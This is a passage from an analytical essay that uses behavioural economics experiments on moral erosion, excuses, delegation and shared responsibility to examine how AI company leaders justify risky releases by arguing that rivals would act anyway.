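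People's behaviour after leaving the market is more like moral erosion in the strict sense. When they decided alone again, with no one to replace them, they asked for about 20 cents less than before to cancel a donation. But the fall was equally large after the market with three trades each, where every trader could still prevent some harm, so the replacement argument was probably not the cause. People who had been in either of these markets also underestimated how much the others cared about the donations. They had seen others trade because they expected to be replaced, and mistook this for selfishness. Companies that interpreted their rivals' releases in the same way would overestimate r, and would then act in ways that confirmed their rivals' estimates.

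### When competition leaves conduct unchanged

People in these experiments could choose only whether to cause a fixed harm, but a company can also stay in business and change how it operates. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) analyse that choice in *The Morality of Markets* and conclude that stronger competition need not make companies behave worse, even when customers prefer the less ethical product.

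Their supplier sets a price p and a standard of conduct a. A higher standard may raise the cost of each unit, c(a), and may also put customers off by an amount worth φ(a) to them in money. An example is a doctor who refuses to overprescribe opioids. Customers respond to the net price, p̂ = p + φ(a). The supplier wants profit but also cares, with weight α, about the social value W(a) of each unit sold. In the simplest version, the supplier maximises

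V = [p̂ − φ(a) − c(a) + αW(a)] · D(p̂)

where D is demand. Whatever the net price, it pays to choose the a that makes the bracket as large as possible, which means

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

Demand does not appear in this condition, so when competition changes demand, it changes the price and the number of sales but not the standard of conduct. This is because two effects cancel out. When customers can easily switch, a high standard drives more of them away, but competition also lowers the profit on each sale, so the supplier loses less with each customer who leaves. Dewatripont and Tirole show that the result still holds if the supplier takes account of the harm its rivals would do in its place.

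The result depends on three assumptions, set out by Baland and Ferroni (2026) in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*: people's moral concern grows in proportion to the amount traded, prices can move freely, and the cost of better conduct is proportional to output. Dewatripont and Tirole themselves show that if prices cannot move and customers prefer lax suppliers, more competition makes conduct worse, as the public debate assumes. The lenient emissions stations would fit this case if they could not cut their fees. A very ethical supplier, or a non-profit, can face the same difficulty because it has to break even. Once its margin is gone, it can no longer offset a higher standard with a lower price, and it starts to copy its less ethical rivals.

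Baland and Ferroni add a case in which customers see only the industry's average conduct, not each company's. This divides the term φ′ in the condition by n, the number of companies. If customers value good conduct, each company bears the full cost of its own but receives only a fraction of the reward, so conduct worsens as n grows. If customers dislike good conduct, conduct improves as n grows.

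AI developers probably do not meet all these conditions. Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities costs much the same whether a thousand people later use it or a hundred million, so the cost of this part of good conduct is not proportional to output, and a company that loses customers to rivals has less reason to pay it. Buyers also struggle to judge how carefully a developer has worked. And a developer that needs outside money for its next training run may be close to the supplier that has to break even. Competition could then lower its standards even if its leaders never thought about who would replace them. The model is a reason not to assume that rivalry naturally erodes morals, but it gives little reason to expect AI companies to escape that erosion.

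### Who estimates r and k

In all of these experiments, the rules fix what happens if a person abstains. The replacement does exactly as much harm as the original person would have, because the mouse dies or the donation is lost whoever takes the money, so k equals h. Subjects can estimate r by guessing how people much like themselves would act. The leader of an AI company has to estimate both k and r, which means judging how soon a rival would reach the same point, whether it would go ahead, and how carefully. The leader also has money, status and years of work at stake in the answer.

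This makes motivated belief, which a person holds partly because it suits him, the most likely way for a replacement excuse to enter his decisions. He may be sincere and care about the harm. He may even weigh h against r·k carefully, but only after settling on values of r and k that let him do what he already wanted to do. His estimates don't need to be far off, either. If h is 10, k is 10 and r is 0.7, acting does 3 units of counterfactual harm. If he raises k to 12 and r to 0.9, acting seems to prevent 0.8 units. An informed person could defend either pair of values.

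The experiments offer little direct support for this suspicion. Falk and colleagues asked 87 people who had no part in the charity experiment to guess how likely a group member was to be pivotal. On average, members rated themselves slightly more pivotal than these outsiders did, which would give them less of an excuse, but the difference was not reliable. Ziegler and colleagues had 41 spectators follow the market screens. Traders' beliefs were slightly more self-serving than the spectators' beliefs, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

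These findings deserve some weight because the subjects stated their beliefs after choosing or just before, when they had a motive to justify themselves. But they had little need to distort their estimates. Replacement was so likely that even an honest estimate gave a consequentialist good reason to take the money. The experimenters also paid for accurate guesses about the others, and the answer was available within minutes. An AI leader's honest estimate may not justify going ahead, no one pays him to be accurate, and if he goes ahead he will never find out what his rivals would have done had he stopped.

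An experiment that Falk and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper suggests that people want relief from responsibility and will give up money for it. Each person, acting alone, chose the probability that a mouse would die and received that percentage of 20 euros. Someone who only weighs the money against the mouse should choose zero or 100 per cent, since each extra percentage point brings the same money and the same added risk. Yet more than 30 per cent of people chose something in between, and they took longer to decide, which suggests that they were torn. Fewer people saved the mouse for certain than when the only options were to save it or kill it. The uncertainty seems to have helped some people think well of themselves while taking part of the money. A leader who is unsure what his rivals would do already has this kind of uncertainty without giving up any money for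 it.

Belief about k is probably easier to distort than belief about r. A rival's progress leaves some public evidence, such as test scores and release dates, whereas "we are more careful than they are" is a flattering judgement that is hard to check. The leaders of two companies may each sincerely believe that the other company would do more harm, but at least one of them is wrong.

None of this proves that a particular leader is deceiving himself. He has an interest in believing that rivals would go on, but he may also know more about them than his critics do, and critics have interests too. A fairer test, based on the method of the experiments, is to compare his estimates with those of well-informed people who gain nothing from the answer. Another is to watch what he does about r. A leader who sincerely regrets that rivals would replace him has reason to support whatever would make that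 less likely, such as a binding rule for all companies or a promise to stop if the others do. A leader using the argument as an excuse would not welcome a lower r, because it would weaken his excuse.

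## Uncertain and diffuse victims

A student in the Bonn experiment who took the ten euros knew that a particular mouse would die. The student was in no danger, and the mouse gained nothing from the choice. An AI accident, by contrast, may never happen, and nobody can say in advance whom it would hurt. The company's leaders could be among the victims, and the model that endangers people might also help to cure their diseases.

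Some of these differences should make people more willing to cause harm, and others less. They may also affect general selfishness without affecting the replacement excuse, which is that a rival would cause the harm anyway. A leader who cares nothing for strangers needs no excuse, and one who does care may need either that excuse or the belief that the harm is unlikely.

### Risk as a reason to keep the money

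Donors give less when their gift may achieve nothing, and this can be sensible. *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (Exley, 2016) looked for any reduction that was not sensible by comparing how the same people valued a risky donation when their own money was at stake and when it was not.

Exley recruited 100 students at Stanford. She first found the donation to the American Red Cross that each student valued as highly as ten dollars for themselves. She excluded 42 students who preferred the ten dollars even to a 30-dollar donation, and one whose answers were inconsistent. The average donation for the other 57 was $17.30. Each of them then valued lotteries that gave the Red Cross their own donation amount with a probability of between 5 and 95 per cent, and otherwise nothing. The alternative was a smaller but certain donation in some choices and a certain payment to the student in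 others.

A 5 per cent risk that the Red Cross would get nothing lowered the lottery's value to students by 8 per cent when they compared it with a certain donation, and by 32 per cent when they compared it with money for themselves. On average, a student who would give up $10 for a certain donation would therefore give up only about $6.80 for a 95 per cent chance of it. Exley found a similar pattern when the money went to another student instead of a charity.

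*Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports a replication in Pittsburgh, with a children's hospital as the charity and 56 students in the main analysis. The excuse effect appeared again but was about half as large. Having their own money at stake lowered students' valuations of risky donations by an average of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 9.8 in the original. Exley had also found that students overvalued risky payments to themselves when the alternative was a donation, but this result did not replicate reliably.

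Exley's lottery resembles the choice of someone who may be replaced. If a rival steps in with probability r, abstaining prevents the harm with probability 1 − r, so a 5 per cent chance of a wasted donation corresponds to an r of 0.05. If people treat rivals as they treat lotteries, they overweight r, which is the replacement excuse in the strict sense. But in both experiments the excuse was strongest when the donation was almost certain to arrive. The excuse would therefore affect decisions most when a rival is unlikely to step in, and have little extra effect on a leader who correctly estimates r at 0.9. People may also treat a competitor, whom they can blame, differently from a lottery.

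Doubt about the harm does not strengthen the replacement argument, since it applies equally to the harm a rival would do. But it means a leader can underestimate the harm as well as overestimate the chance of being replaced. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and an equally dangerous rival would enter with probability 0.7 if the leader held back, but would stay out if the leader went ahead. Going ahead raises the chance of disaster by 3 percentage points. A leader who puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent and the probability of replacement at 0.9 will calculate an increase of only half a point, a sixth of the true figure.

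### Vague odds

Exley's students knew the exact odds, but no one knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. Economists call unknown odds ambiguous, and people usually dislike them. Haisley and Weber (2010), in *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, showed that people can lose this dislike when ambiguity helps them justify unfairness. Participants chose between a fairly equal division of money and an unfair one. The unfair division gave the other person less and made that person's payment depend on a lottery with a 50 per cent chance. More participants chose it when the odds were ambiguous than when they knew them, although the true odds were the same. They also overestimated what the ambiguous lottery was worth to the other person.

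Haisley and Weber (2005), in an earlier version of the work titled *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness*, reported that this bias persisted even when participants were paid for accurate estimates. But the extra unfairness disappeared when participants were bound by the negative view of ambiguity they had formed before they had a motive to like it. This is some reason to trust leaders' estimates of danger more if they made them before a particular model was at stake.

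Ahumada and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Di Tella and others on beliefs about a partner. People who could gain more by acting selfishly towards the partner adjusted their beliefs about what the partner would do in ways that helped justify their choice. The evidence was slightly weaker than economists normally require, and beliefs about people in general did not shift. The result still supports the suspicion of motivated belief better than the mouse and vaccine experiments did, because a leader's estimate of r concerns a few specific rivals, not people in general.

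In most experiments the researcher decides how much people know, but a company can often find out more by testing its model. Dana and colleagues (2007) studied what happens when people can choose not to know. When participants knew that the option that paid them best would hurt another person, 26 per cent took it. Others were not told whether it would, but could find out for free. Half of them did not look, and all of those took the better-paid option. When that option did hurt the other person, 63 per cent of everyone who could choose whether to find out took it. Ahumada and colleagues found an effect of similar size with 213 people, which makes this the most secure of the three results they tested. The effect occurs without a rival, so it is evidence of selfishness and not of the replacement excuse. It is hard to apply to a company because safety tests take time and money, and a company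 that skips one may be doing so to save both.

Exley found that people who avoided information also tended to use risk as an excuse, but Ahumada and colleagues found no such link. A leader who plays down the danger of his own model may therefore be honest about his rivals. Uncertainty can also make people behave better. Chen and Zhong found that it increased sharing and reduced lying in some games.

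### Bribes that may cause an accident

In *A corruption dilemma*, Ahloy, Gilland and Hamman (2024) studied harm that was uncertain and also fell on the person who caused it. Their first experiment put 152 students at Florida State University into groups of three citizens and one official. A citizen could bribe the official for a service worth 12 units, or about two dollars. In each of five periods, a citizen had a 2 per cent chance of causing an accident, or 12 per cent if they had bribed the official. An accident cost 16 units each to the person who caused it and to another group member picked at random.

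On average, a bribe therefore cost the briber about 8 units in accidents and the rest of the group another 8. The briber gained about 4 units overall, not counting the bribe itself, while the group as a whole lost about 4.

In a second version, players knew only that a briber's chance of causing an accident was between 5 and 20 per cent, and everyone else's between 0 and 5. Citizens were 26.5 percentage points more likely to offer a bribe than when players knew the exact odds. In a third version, players knew the exact odds and accidents hurt only the person who caused them. Bribery was 11.7 points higher than when accidents also hurt others, but this difference could be due to chance.

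Players given vague odds estimated a higher risk of loss than players who knew the odds, although Ahloy and colleagues suggest that vague odds let players believe accidents were unlikely. The players given vague odds also expected more of the others to bribe, so they may have been following what they took to be normal behaviour. Across the experiment, players were 12.6 percentage points more likely to offer a bribe for each additional group member they expected to offer one.

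This resembles the replacement argument, which could not have justified the bribes because each bribe made accidents more likely and did not take the place of another player's. The players may have thought it unfair to hold back alone, or assumed that others were like themselves. Developers are in much the same position when criminals can misuse their models.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, the bribe bought a driving licence without an exam. Some players were safe drivers, whose bribes added no danger. Those who knew they were safe were 36 percentage points more likely to bribe than those who knew they would be dangerous. When players had only hints about their type, their beliefs about how safe they were had no reliable effect on whether they bribed. Players whose type depended on a quiz about road rules did not overrate their own safety and, if anything, underrated it. This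 is mild evidence against the suspicion that every developer will think it is the careful one, though students have much less invested in their driving quiz scores than founders have in their companies.

The corruption experiment supports the prediction that vague odds lead people to take more risks with others' safety. It is less clear that vague odds have this effect by strengthening an excuse, and the result provides little evidence about replacement.

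### Victims nobody can name

Economists and psychologists long believed that people care more about a particular victim than about an unknown one. Thomas Schelling wrote in 1968 that the death of a particular person evokes "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe", most of which disappears when the death is statistical. If so, the leaders of AI companies, whose possible victims are unknown, should be less reluctant to risk harm than someone with a mouse in his care.

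The effect of identifying a victim is hard to test, because a name or a photograph also tells people something about the victim. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this by telling people only whether the victim had already been chosen. In their laboratory experiment, 76 students each received ten dollars, and half then lost it in a draw. Those who kept their money could give some to one of the losers, without learning who it was. They gave $3.42 on average if they had drawn the loser's number before deciding, and $2.12 if they were to draw it afterwards.

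In a second experiment, Small and Loewenstein paid 234 people in Pittsburgh five dollars each to complete a survey, then asked them to donate towards a house for a poor family. People gave an average of $2.93 when the charity had already chosen the family from a list, and $2.33 when it had not yet chosen. They were not told which family it was in either case.

Later evidence gives much less support to the idea that people help identified victims more. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis of 41 effects from 22 experiments found an average correlation of 0.05 between identification and helping, which accounts for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in how much people helped. The largest studies found almost no effect, and one with 12,802 participants found a correlation of 0.004. Maier and colleagues later reanalysed these data, adjusting for journals' tendency to publish positive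 results, and estimated the average correlation at 0.002.

Maier and colleagues also repeated a well-known study, *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). It had reported that teaching people about their bias towards identified victims made them give less to those victims and no more to statistical ones. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry of the same name, classes the attempt as failed. Identification explained 0.0 per cent of the variation in giving, and the upper limit of the estimate was 0.3 per cent.

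An argument about AI companies should therefore rely very little on this effect. The failed replication does not directly refute the 2003 experiments, which tested a different form of identification, but those experiments had small samples and only moderately strong statistical support. They also concerned helping people who had suffered a loss, whereas the mouse experiment and AI developers' decisions concern causing one. If unnamed victims do arouse less sympathy, people would act more selfishly in general. They might even use the replacement excuse less often, because they would feel less guilt and so have less need for an excuse.

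### Harm spread over many people

People care more about victims who make up a larger share of the group at risk. Small and Loewenstein describe earlier work by Jenni and Loewenstein, who tested four explanations for the special treatment of identified victims and found strong support only for this one. A disease that kills all 100 people in a group disturbs us more than one that kills 100 people across a whole country. On this account, crimes committed with AI against a few thousand people around the world would arouse little concern. Human extinction should arouse a great deal, because the victims would be the entire group, even though no one could name them beforehand.

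The claim that people feel more for one victim than for several has less support. Kogut and Ritov reported in 2005 that people were willing to give more for a single identified child than for a group of eight. In a later replication with 1,835 Americans, people apparently offered about as much for one child as for eight, whether or not the children were identified, though the donations were hypothetical. This suggests that concern may not grow with the number of victims, which matters when there could be billions of them, but it does not show callousness towards groups.

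Experiments on bribery give similar results. Ahloy and colleagues describe one by Abbink and others in which each corrupt deal harmed all the other participants, but the harm had no significant effect on how people behaved. Cameron and others found that the size of the harm made no difference. Barr and Serra found that fewer people offered bribes when the harm was larger, but only if the instructions called the payment a bribe. These experiments varied whether there was harm, or how much, so they do not show what happens when the same harm is spread across more people.

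Harm spread over many victims is different from harm that has many causes. Unlike adding victims, adding companies can change the probability that a rival would step in. It also makes an accident harder to trace to any one company. So if diffuse harm encourages the replacement excuse, the number of companies is a more likely reason than the number of victims.

### Leaders in the same danger

The gas that killed the mice posed no danger to the students in Bonn. A purely selfish student would take the money whatever anyone else did, so the replacement argument could matter only to a student with some concern for the mouse. But it could matter even to a purely selfish leader of an AI company if he could die in the catastrophe he causes.

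Suppose he gains B by going ahead, with a probability p of a catastrophe that kills him along with everyone else. If he abstains, a rival goes ahead with probability r and then causes the catastrophe with probability q. He values his own life at L and everyone else's at A. If the rival would stay out once he goes ahead, he prefers to go ahead when

B > (p − r·q)·(L + A)

L is zero for the student but large for the leader, even if he cares so little about other people that A is zero. If p is 5 per cent, q is 10 per cent and r is 0.9, the chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent if he goes ahead and 9 per cent if he abstains. Even a completely selfish leader would then want to build the model first, without being paid to. When such a leader says that someone else would do it anyway, he may be trying to stay alive rather than ease his conscience. But if the rival would go ahead whatever he does,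 the dangers add up, and fear for his own life is a reason to hold back.

Shared danger should also discourage self-deception, because a leader who wrongly thinks his model is safe may die of the mistake, whereas a student who wrongly thinks his choice is harmless loses nothing. The corruption experiment's evidence is not encouraging. Most of its players could hurt one another, unlike players in a laboratory AI race whose risk was private, but all of them could lose money through their own accidents. In the version where accidents hurt only the person who caused them, a briber had about a 47 per cent chance of at least one loss over the five periods, and players' estimates were up to 17 points too low on average. Without a bribe the chance was about 10 per cent, and their estimates were up to 16 points too high. Both errors made the added risk of bribing look smaller than it was. They may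 have been honest mistakes, since the calculation is difficult, but players made them even with their own money at risk.

Even if a leader judges the danger accurately, only one of the lives at stake is his own. Suppose he accepts a 1 per cent chance of death in return for a fortune and a place in history, as some people accept similar risks for much less. If the danger is a catastrophe that kills everyone, he imposes the same chance on about eight billion others, or 80 million expected deaths. Most of those people have not agreed to the risk and will not share the fortune. His own exposure gives him a reason to take the danger seriously, but not a reason to limit it to what they would accept.

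Shared danger should therefore make leaders more careful than laboratory subjects. It should also weaken the replacement excuse, while making sincere replacement arguments more common. These effects would be small for a leader who expects to be safe, or for harms such as fraud that mostly affect other people.

### Benefits to the people at risk

Amodei cited the benefits of AI as one reason for not stopping its development. A leader who believes a model will save far more lives than it endangers may think pausing is the harmful choice. Whether he is right depends on his estimates of the benefits and dangers, and the mouse experiment provides no evidence about those.

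But if rivals would cause the harm anyway, they would probably bring the benefits anyway too. Let b be the benefits of a company's own model and c those of a rival's. With h and k for the corresponding harms, the net good done by going ahead is

(b − r·c) − (h − r·k)

Suppose b and c are both 12, h and k are both 10, and r is 0.9. Going ahead adds 1.2 units of benefit and 1 unit of harm, for a net gain of 0.2. A leader who discounts the harm because of his rivals, but counts the benefits in full, calculates a net gain of 11. Outsiders can detect this mistake without knowing his private estimates by checking whether he applies r to both the benefits and the harm.

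He might reply that people will die while a pause delays cures. That is a fair point, provided he also counts the harms a pause delays and the safety work others could do during it.

Haisley and Weber's results are a reason to be cautious about a leader's estimate of b. His hopes for medicine or economic growth are at least as vague as the ambiguous lottery in their experiment, and he profits if others share them. He may still be right, and he may have held these hopes long before he could gain from them.

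Leaders who believe in large benefits should be more willing to accept danger to others, because that belief changes what they count as harm. It does not in itself strengthen the replacement excuse, because a leader who is sure his model does more good than harm does not need to argue that a rival would build it. A leader who cites both the benefits and the rival may be less sure of the benefits than he sounds, or may be speaking to people who doubt them.

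## Organisational roles and shared decisions

Unlike the students in Bonn, the chief executive of an AI company has duties to shareholders and often to a stated mission, and he shares his decisions with a board, advisers and staff. This can change what he decides even if he cares about money and harm as much as he would at home, because he can see a profitable decision as a duty to others and share the blame for it with the people around him.

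Neither effect requires a rival. Most experiments on roles test the excuse "it was not only my decision", which is different from a leader thinking "someone else would have done it".

### Acting for an employer

*Delegated Social Responsibility* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents worked for a principal at a flat wage and chose both their effort and a transfer that affected a third party. The transfers were negative on average, contrary to some economists' worry that managers will be generous with their shareholders' money. Agents with more prosocial traits gave no more than others but earned higher total returns. The contract terms influenced agents' behaviour even though nobody could enforce them.

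If managers behave like these agents, we can infer little from a leader's personal kindness about how he will treat outsiders, because he may express it by serving his company well. The goals his company sets for him may matter more. A written mission would then have some importance even where no court would enforce it, but a revenue target would have as much.

### Handing over the decision

People can also hire someone else to make selfish choices for them. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. The principal may feel less responsible because he did not choose the amount, while the agent feels he is only carrying out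 the principal's wishes. An agent who insists on generosity can also expect the principal to hire someone else next time.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured who gets blamed when a decision can be delegated. Groups of four students in Zurich divided 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. The first player could choose a fair split of five points each, or an unfair one that gave nine points each to himself and the second player and one each to the two recipients. He could also leave the choice to the second player, who could not refuse it. A recipient could then spend one point to take up to seven points from the others.

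| Who chose the unfair split | Average points taken from the first player | Average points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after the first delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, after the first player delegated to it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person removed most of the first player's punishment, while delegating to a die, an option given to other groups, removed less. First players seem to have expected delegation to reduce their punishment, since 17 per cent delegated when recipients could not punish and 56 per cent when they could. Delegation was also the most profitable choice. When other students played the game for ten rounds, recipients did not learn to punish delegators more, and delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

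But when recipients could punish, the split was unfair in 39 per cent of groups where delegation was allowed and 38 per cent where it was not. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that delegation shifts blame, but not that it increases harm. Hamman and colleagues provide better evidence that it increases harm, perhaps because their principals could keep choosing agents.

Bartling and Fischbacher suggest measuring a player's responsibility by how much his move raised the probability of the unfair outcome. Based on players' actual choices, that probability was 39 per cent before anyone moved and 40 per cent after the first player delegated. The second player then raised it to 100 per cent. On this measure the first player bears about 2 per cent of the responsibility, although recipients gave him about a quarter of the punishment. But delegating raised the probability by 40 percentage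 points compared with choosing the fair split himself, which would have made it zero. Measuring counterfactual harm requires this comparison. An executive who could stop a release but refers it to a committee that usually approves releases is in the same position.

Companies already hire outsiders to take the blame. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a firm that supplies interim executives and promises that new permanent leaders can start "untainted by any residual negative feelings toward his or her predecessor". But delegation gives away credit as well as blame. *Receiving credit* (2023) reports that people rewarded a player more when he made a fair decision himself than when his delegate made it. A leader who cares about his reputation therefore has reason to announce a pause in his own name and let a committee approve releases.

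### Sharing the decision

Company decisions often need several people to agree. In *Easier Together*, Verbel (2024) tested whether agreement makes wrongdoing easier by comparing bribery, which takes two people, with embezzlement, which takes one. Each of 174 students in Nottingham played both games. Each game had three players, who started with 100 units (ten pounds) each. In the bribery game, if a citizen offered a bribe and an official accepted it, both gained 20 units and a third person lost 40. In the embezzlement game, the official alone could produce the same payoffs. As officials, 59 per cent of students would accept a bribe and 50 per cent would embezzle.

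The replacement argument cannot explain the difference, because once the citizen has offered the bribe, the official alone decides whether the third person loses money. Verbel attributes the difference to shared responsibility, which is plausible, but an official who refuses a bribe also disappoints the person who offered it, while an embezzler has no request to refuse. In another version, embezzlement cost the other two players 10 units each, and 60 per cent embezzled. The size and distribution of the loss therefore mattered about as much as having a partner.

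Sharing a decision does not always make people behave worse. Verbel cites two studies in which groups were more willing than individuals to make corrupt deals. But in a third study he cites, by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, pairs were no more likely than individuals to offer a bribe in a single round, and less likely to do so over repeated rounds. The repeated version is closer to a board, whose members have to work together again. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* reports that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals but no less sensitive to moral norms. Since the replacement argument is about consequences, a board may give it more weight than its members would alone. Whether that improves the decision depends on how well the board estimates r.

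Outsiders also have trouble deciding which member of a group to blame. In a 2015 experiment by Bartling and others, three people chose in turn between an equal and an unequal split, and recipients gave the heaviest punishment to the person whose choice decided the outcome. Kraus (2026), in *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, repeated the experiment with 270 participants but varied which split was preselected and how people got their roles. This time, the first person to choose the unequal split was punished most. If that holds among companies, the first to release a dangerous kind of model would take most of the blame, and those that followed would be better protected from it.

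### When one person is enough

In the experiment by Falk and colleagues, a group could save its mice only if all eight members refused the money. Inside a company, one person may be able to prevent harm, for instance by reporting a hidden danger or using a veto. In such cases, a larger group makes it easier for each member to leave the task to the others, but it is also more likely to include somebody willing to do it.

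Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, analyses which effect is stronger. Suppose a proportion γ of people are moral, in the sense that the good outcome is worth more to them (b) than it costs them to secure it (c). A moral person alone always acts, so the outcome occurs with probability γ. In a group of n, let p be the probability that any given member acts. If moral people are common, each of them is indifferent between acting and waiting when the chance that nobody else acts equals the ratio of cost to benefit:

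(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/b

The chance that at least one member acts is then

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose c/b is 0.4 and 90 per cent of people are moral. One person deciding alone secures the good outcome 90 per cent of the time. In a pair, each member's probability of acting, p, falls to 0.6, so the pair secures it only 84 per cent of the time. If only 30 per cent of people are moral, a moral member of a pair expects little help, so she always acts. The pair then succeeds 51 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for one person.

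In Campos-Mercade's laboratory experiment, one, two or three people each had ten euros and could pay three to give five to a recipient who had none. He first identified those who paid when they alone could help, then told people whether their pool contained many or few such helpers. Helpers in a group were less likely to pay when the pool contained many of them. The recipient was more likely to get help from one person than from a group in those pools, but less likely in pools with few helpers. He also examined 80 studies of bystanders. The group was more likely to help in 48 of them and the lone bystander in 32. The lone bystander was generally more likely to help than the group in studies where more than about 80 per cent of lone bystanders helped.

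Reporting a danger at work can end someone's career, so the share of staff willing to do it may be well below 80 per cent. If so, an AI company is safer when several people know about a problem and can each act on it. But if a company has recruited staff who are unusually willing to speak up, it may do better to give one of them a clear duty to report problems.

The same rule works very differently between companies. One conscientious director with a veto can stop her own company, but if any one of several developers can cause a catastrophe, all of them have to hold back to prevent it, as the eight people in the mouse experiment had to.

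### Roles that attract blame

A role can also make a person more accountable. In *Attribution of responsibility for corrupt decisions*, Montero, Possajennikov and Verbel (2024) tested whether people blame the citizen or the public official more for a bribe. They assigned 1,167 students to versions of the bribery game in which either the victim or an uninvolved observer rated both parties from −9 (an angry red face) to 9 (a happy green one). The citizen proposed the bribe in some groups and the official in others.

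When the bribe went through, officials received an average score of −6.17 and citizens −5.28. It made little difference who had proposed the bribe. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants also held officials more responsible. The observers, who had lost nothing, judged almost as harshly as the victims. When the instructions replaced "citizen" and "official" with letters and did not mention corruption, the judgements were milder, especially those of observers.

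This suggests that people expect more of someone whose title carries a duty. They may therefore judge a safety officer who approved a dangerous release more harshly than an engineer who worked on it. But the finding about public officials may not apply to company officers, because people associate public office with enforcing the law. Heavier blame also doesn't guarantee better conduct. In Verbel's experiment, where nobody could express a judgement, the same students accepted bribes when playing officials about as often as they offered them when playing citizens.

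### Replacing an employee and replacing a company

Andrew Fastow's remark about Enron concerned one employee taking another's place, while Boris Johnson's defence of arms sales concerned one country taking another's. Even when another employee would almost certainly step in, it can be far from certain that another country would.

Suppose a company asks an engineer to prepare a risky model for release, and she refuses. The company already has the model, the computers and a plan, so it needs only another engineer, and the probability of finding one might be 98 per cent. If the company decides against the release, a rival would have to develop a model of similar ability and decide to release it. Suppose the probability of that is 60 per cent. Either company's release would do 10 units of harm, and the rival would not release its model if the first company did.

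By refusing, the company can prevent an average of 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4 units of harm. The engineer's refusal stops the company only 2 per cent of the time, so she prevents 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 units, a fiftieth as much. A chief executive who speaks as if his company were as replaceable as the engineer implies that he could prevent only 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 units, instead of 4. A new engineer may also start within days, while a rival may need months to take the company's place.

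The executive is also an employee. If the board would replace him with someone who would continue, he has less power to prevent harm than the company does. If there is a 50% chance of that, his decision to stop prevents 2 of the 4 units of harm on average. He can honestly say that his power is limited, but that is a reason to ask the board what it would do before assuming the answer. It does not reduce the responsibility of the board, which can prevent all 4 units.

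Laboratory experiments tend to combine the two kinds of replacement. In the vaccine market where any trader could make every trade, another trader could step in within moments and do the same harm, which is much more like the engineer's situation than the company's. So the surge in harmful trading that Ziegler and colleagues found is better evidence about staff who carry out a decision than about the leaders who make it.

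Employees are not always replaceable. A researcher with rare skills may take months to replace, and staff who refuse together may be impossible to replace. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and brought him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. They were defending their chief executive rather than opposing a release, but the episode shows that employees who have little power individually can overturn a board's decision by acting together.

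### Boards, public benefit and safety officers

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI became one in October 2025. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. Directors therefore cannot claim that the law requires them to put profit above everything else. But the public cannot sue to enforce this duty, because only shareholders with a minimum holding can.

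A mission may even make the replacement argument more attractive, because a director who must consider the public can argue that her careful company serves people best by staying ahead of careless rivals. She would have to estimate r and k while answering to shareholders.

Some arrangements give power to fewer people. In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose a growing share of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that a safety committee of its controlling nonprofit could halt a release. A body that can stop a model on its own is clearly responsible if it fails to do so. Executives can also refer difficult decisions to it, and its members may individually escape blame. *Group moral discount* reports four experiments on suspiciously successful groups, in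 which people judged members less harshly and punished them less when assessing them separately than when assessing the group as a whole.

A safety officer is pivotal if her objection stops a release until the board overrules her in writing. Each director whose vote is needed to overrule her is then pivotal too. If she only advises, her title exposes her to blame for harm she has no power to prevent, and the chief executive can cite her review when he goes ahead.

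## Public scrutiny and social norms

A safety officer's title exposes her to blame only if people find out what she approved and think it was wrong. Being watched means others may learn what someone did. A social norm is a shared view of what people ought to do, which they expect others to hold and enforce. The students in Bonn chose anonymously, whatever norms they held. But the head of an AI company is watched by several audiences, who may disagree about what he ought to do.

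Scrutiny deters conduct only when the people watching disapprove of it. If shareholders want faster growth, a chief executive benefits from letting them see him start a training run early, though employees who fear the model may think less of him for it. A norm can also restrain someone when nobody is watching, because he would feel guilty about breaking it. Levitt and List treat scrutiny and norms as separate quantities in their model, but they assume that closer scrutiny does more to discourage a wrong act, which is true only if the people watching also think the act is wrong.

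### What observation changes

On average, people behave a little better when others can see them. In 2018 Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson combined 134 estimates of how observation affects generosity, cooperation and similar conduct. They found an average correlation of 0.14, which implies that observation accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The evidence on honesty is more scattered. In a small study from 2006, Bateson, Nettle and Roberts hung pictures above an honesty box for coffee at Newcastle University, and people paid nearly three times as much in weeks with a picture of eyes as in weeks with a picture of flowers. In 2019 Dear, Dutton and Fox pooled 15 later experiments with pictures of eyes and estimated that they reduced the risk of antisocial behaviour by 35 per cent. But Northover and colleagues found in 2017 that such pictures do not make people more generous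 overall.

Observation may change what company leaders say more than what they do, because outsiders hear their speeches but see few of their decisions. The public can check whether a chief executive called for caution or when a model went on sale, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether the executive let the model help train its successor or dropped a safety test that would have taken another month.

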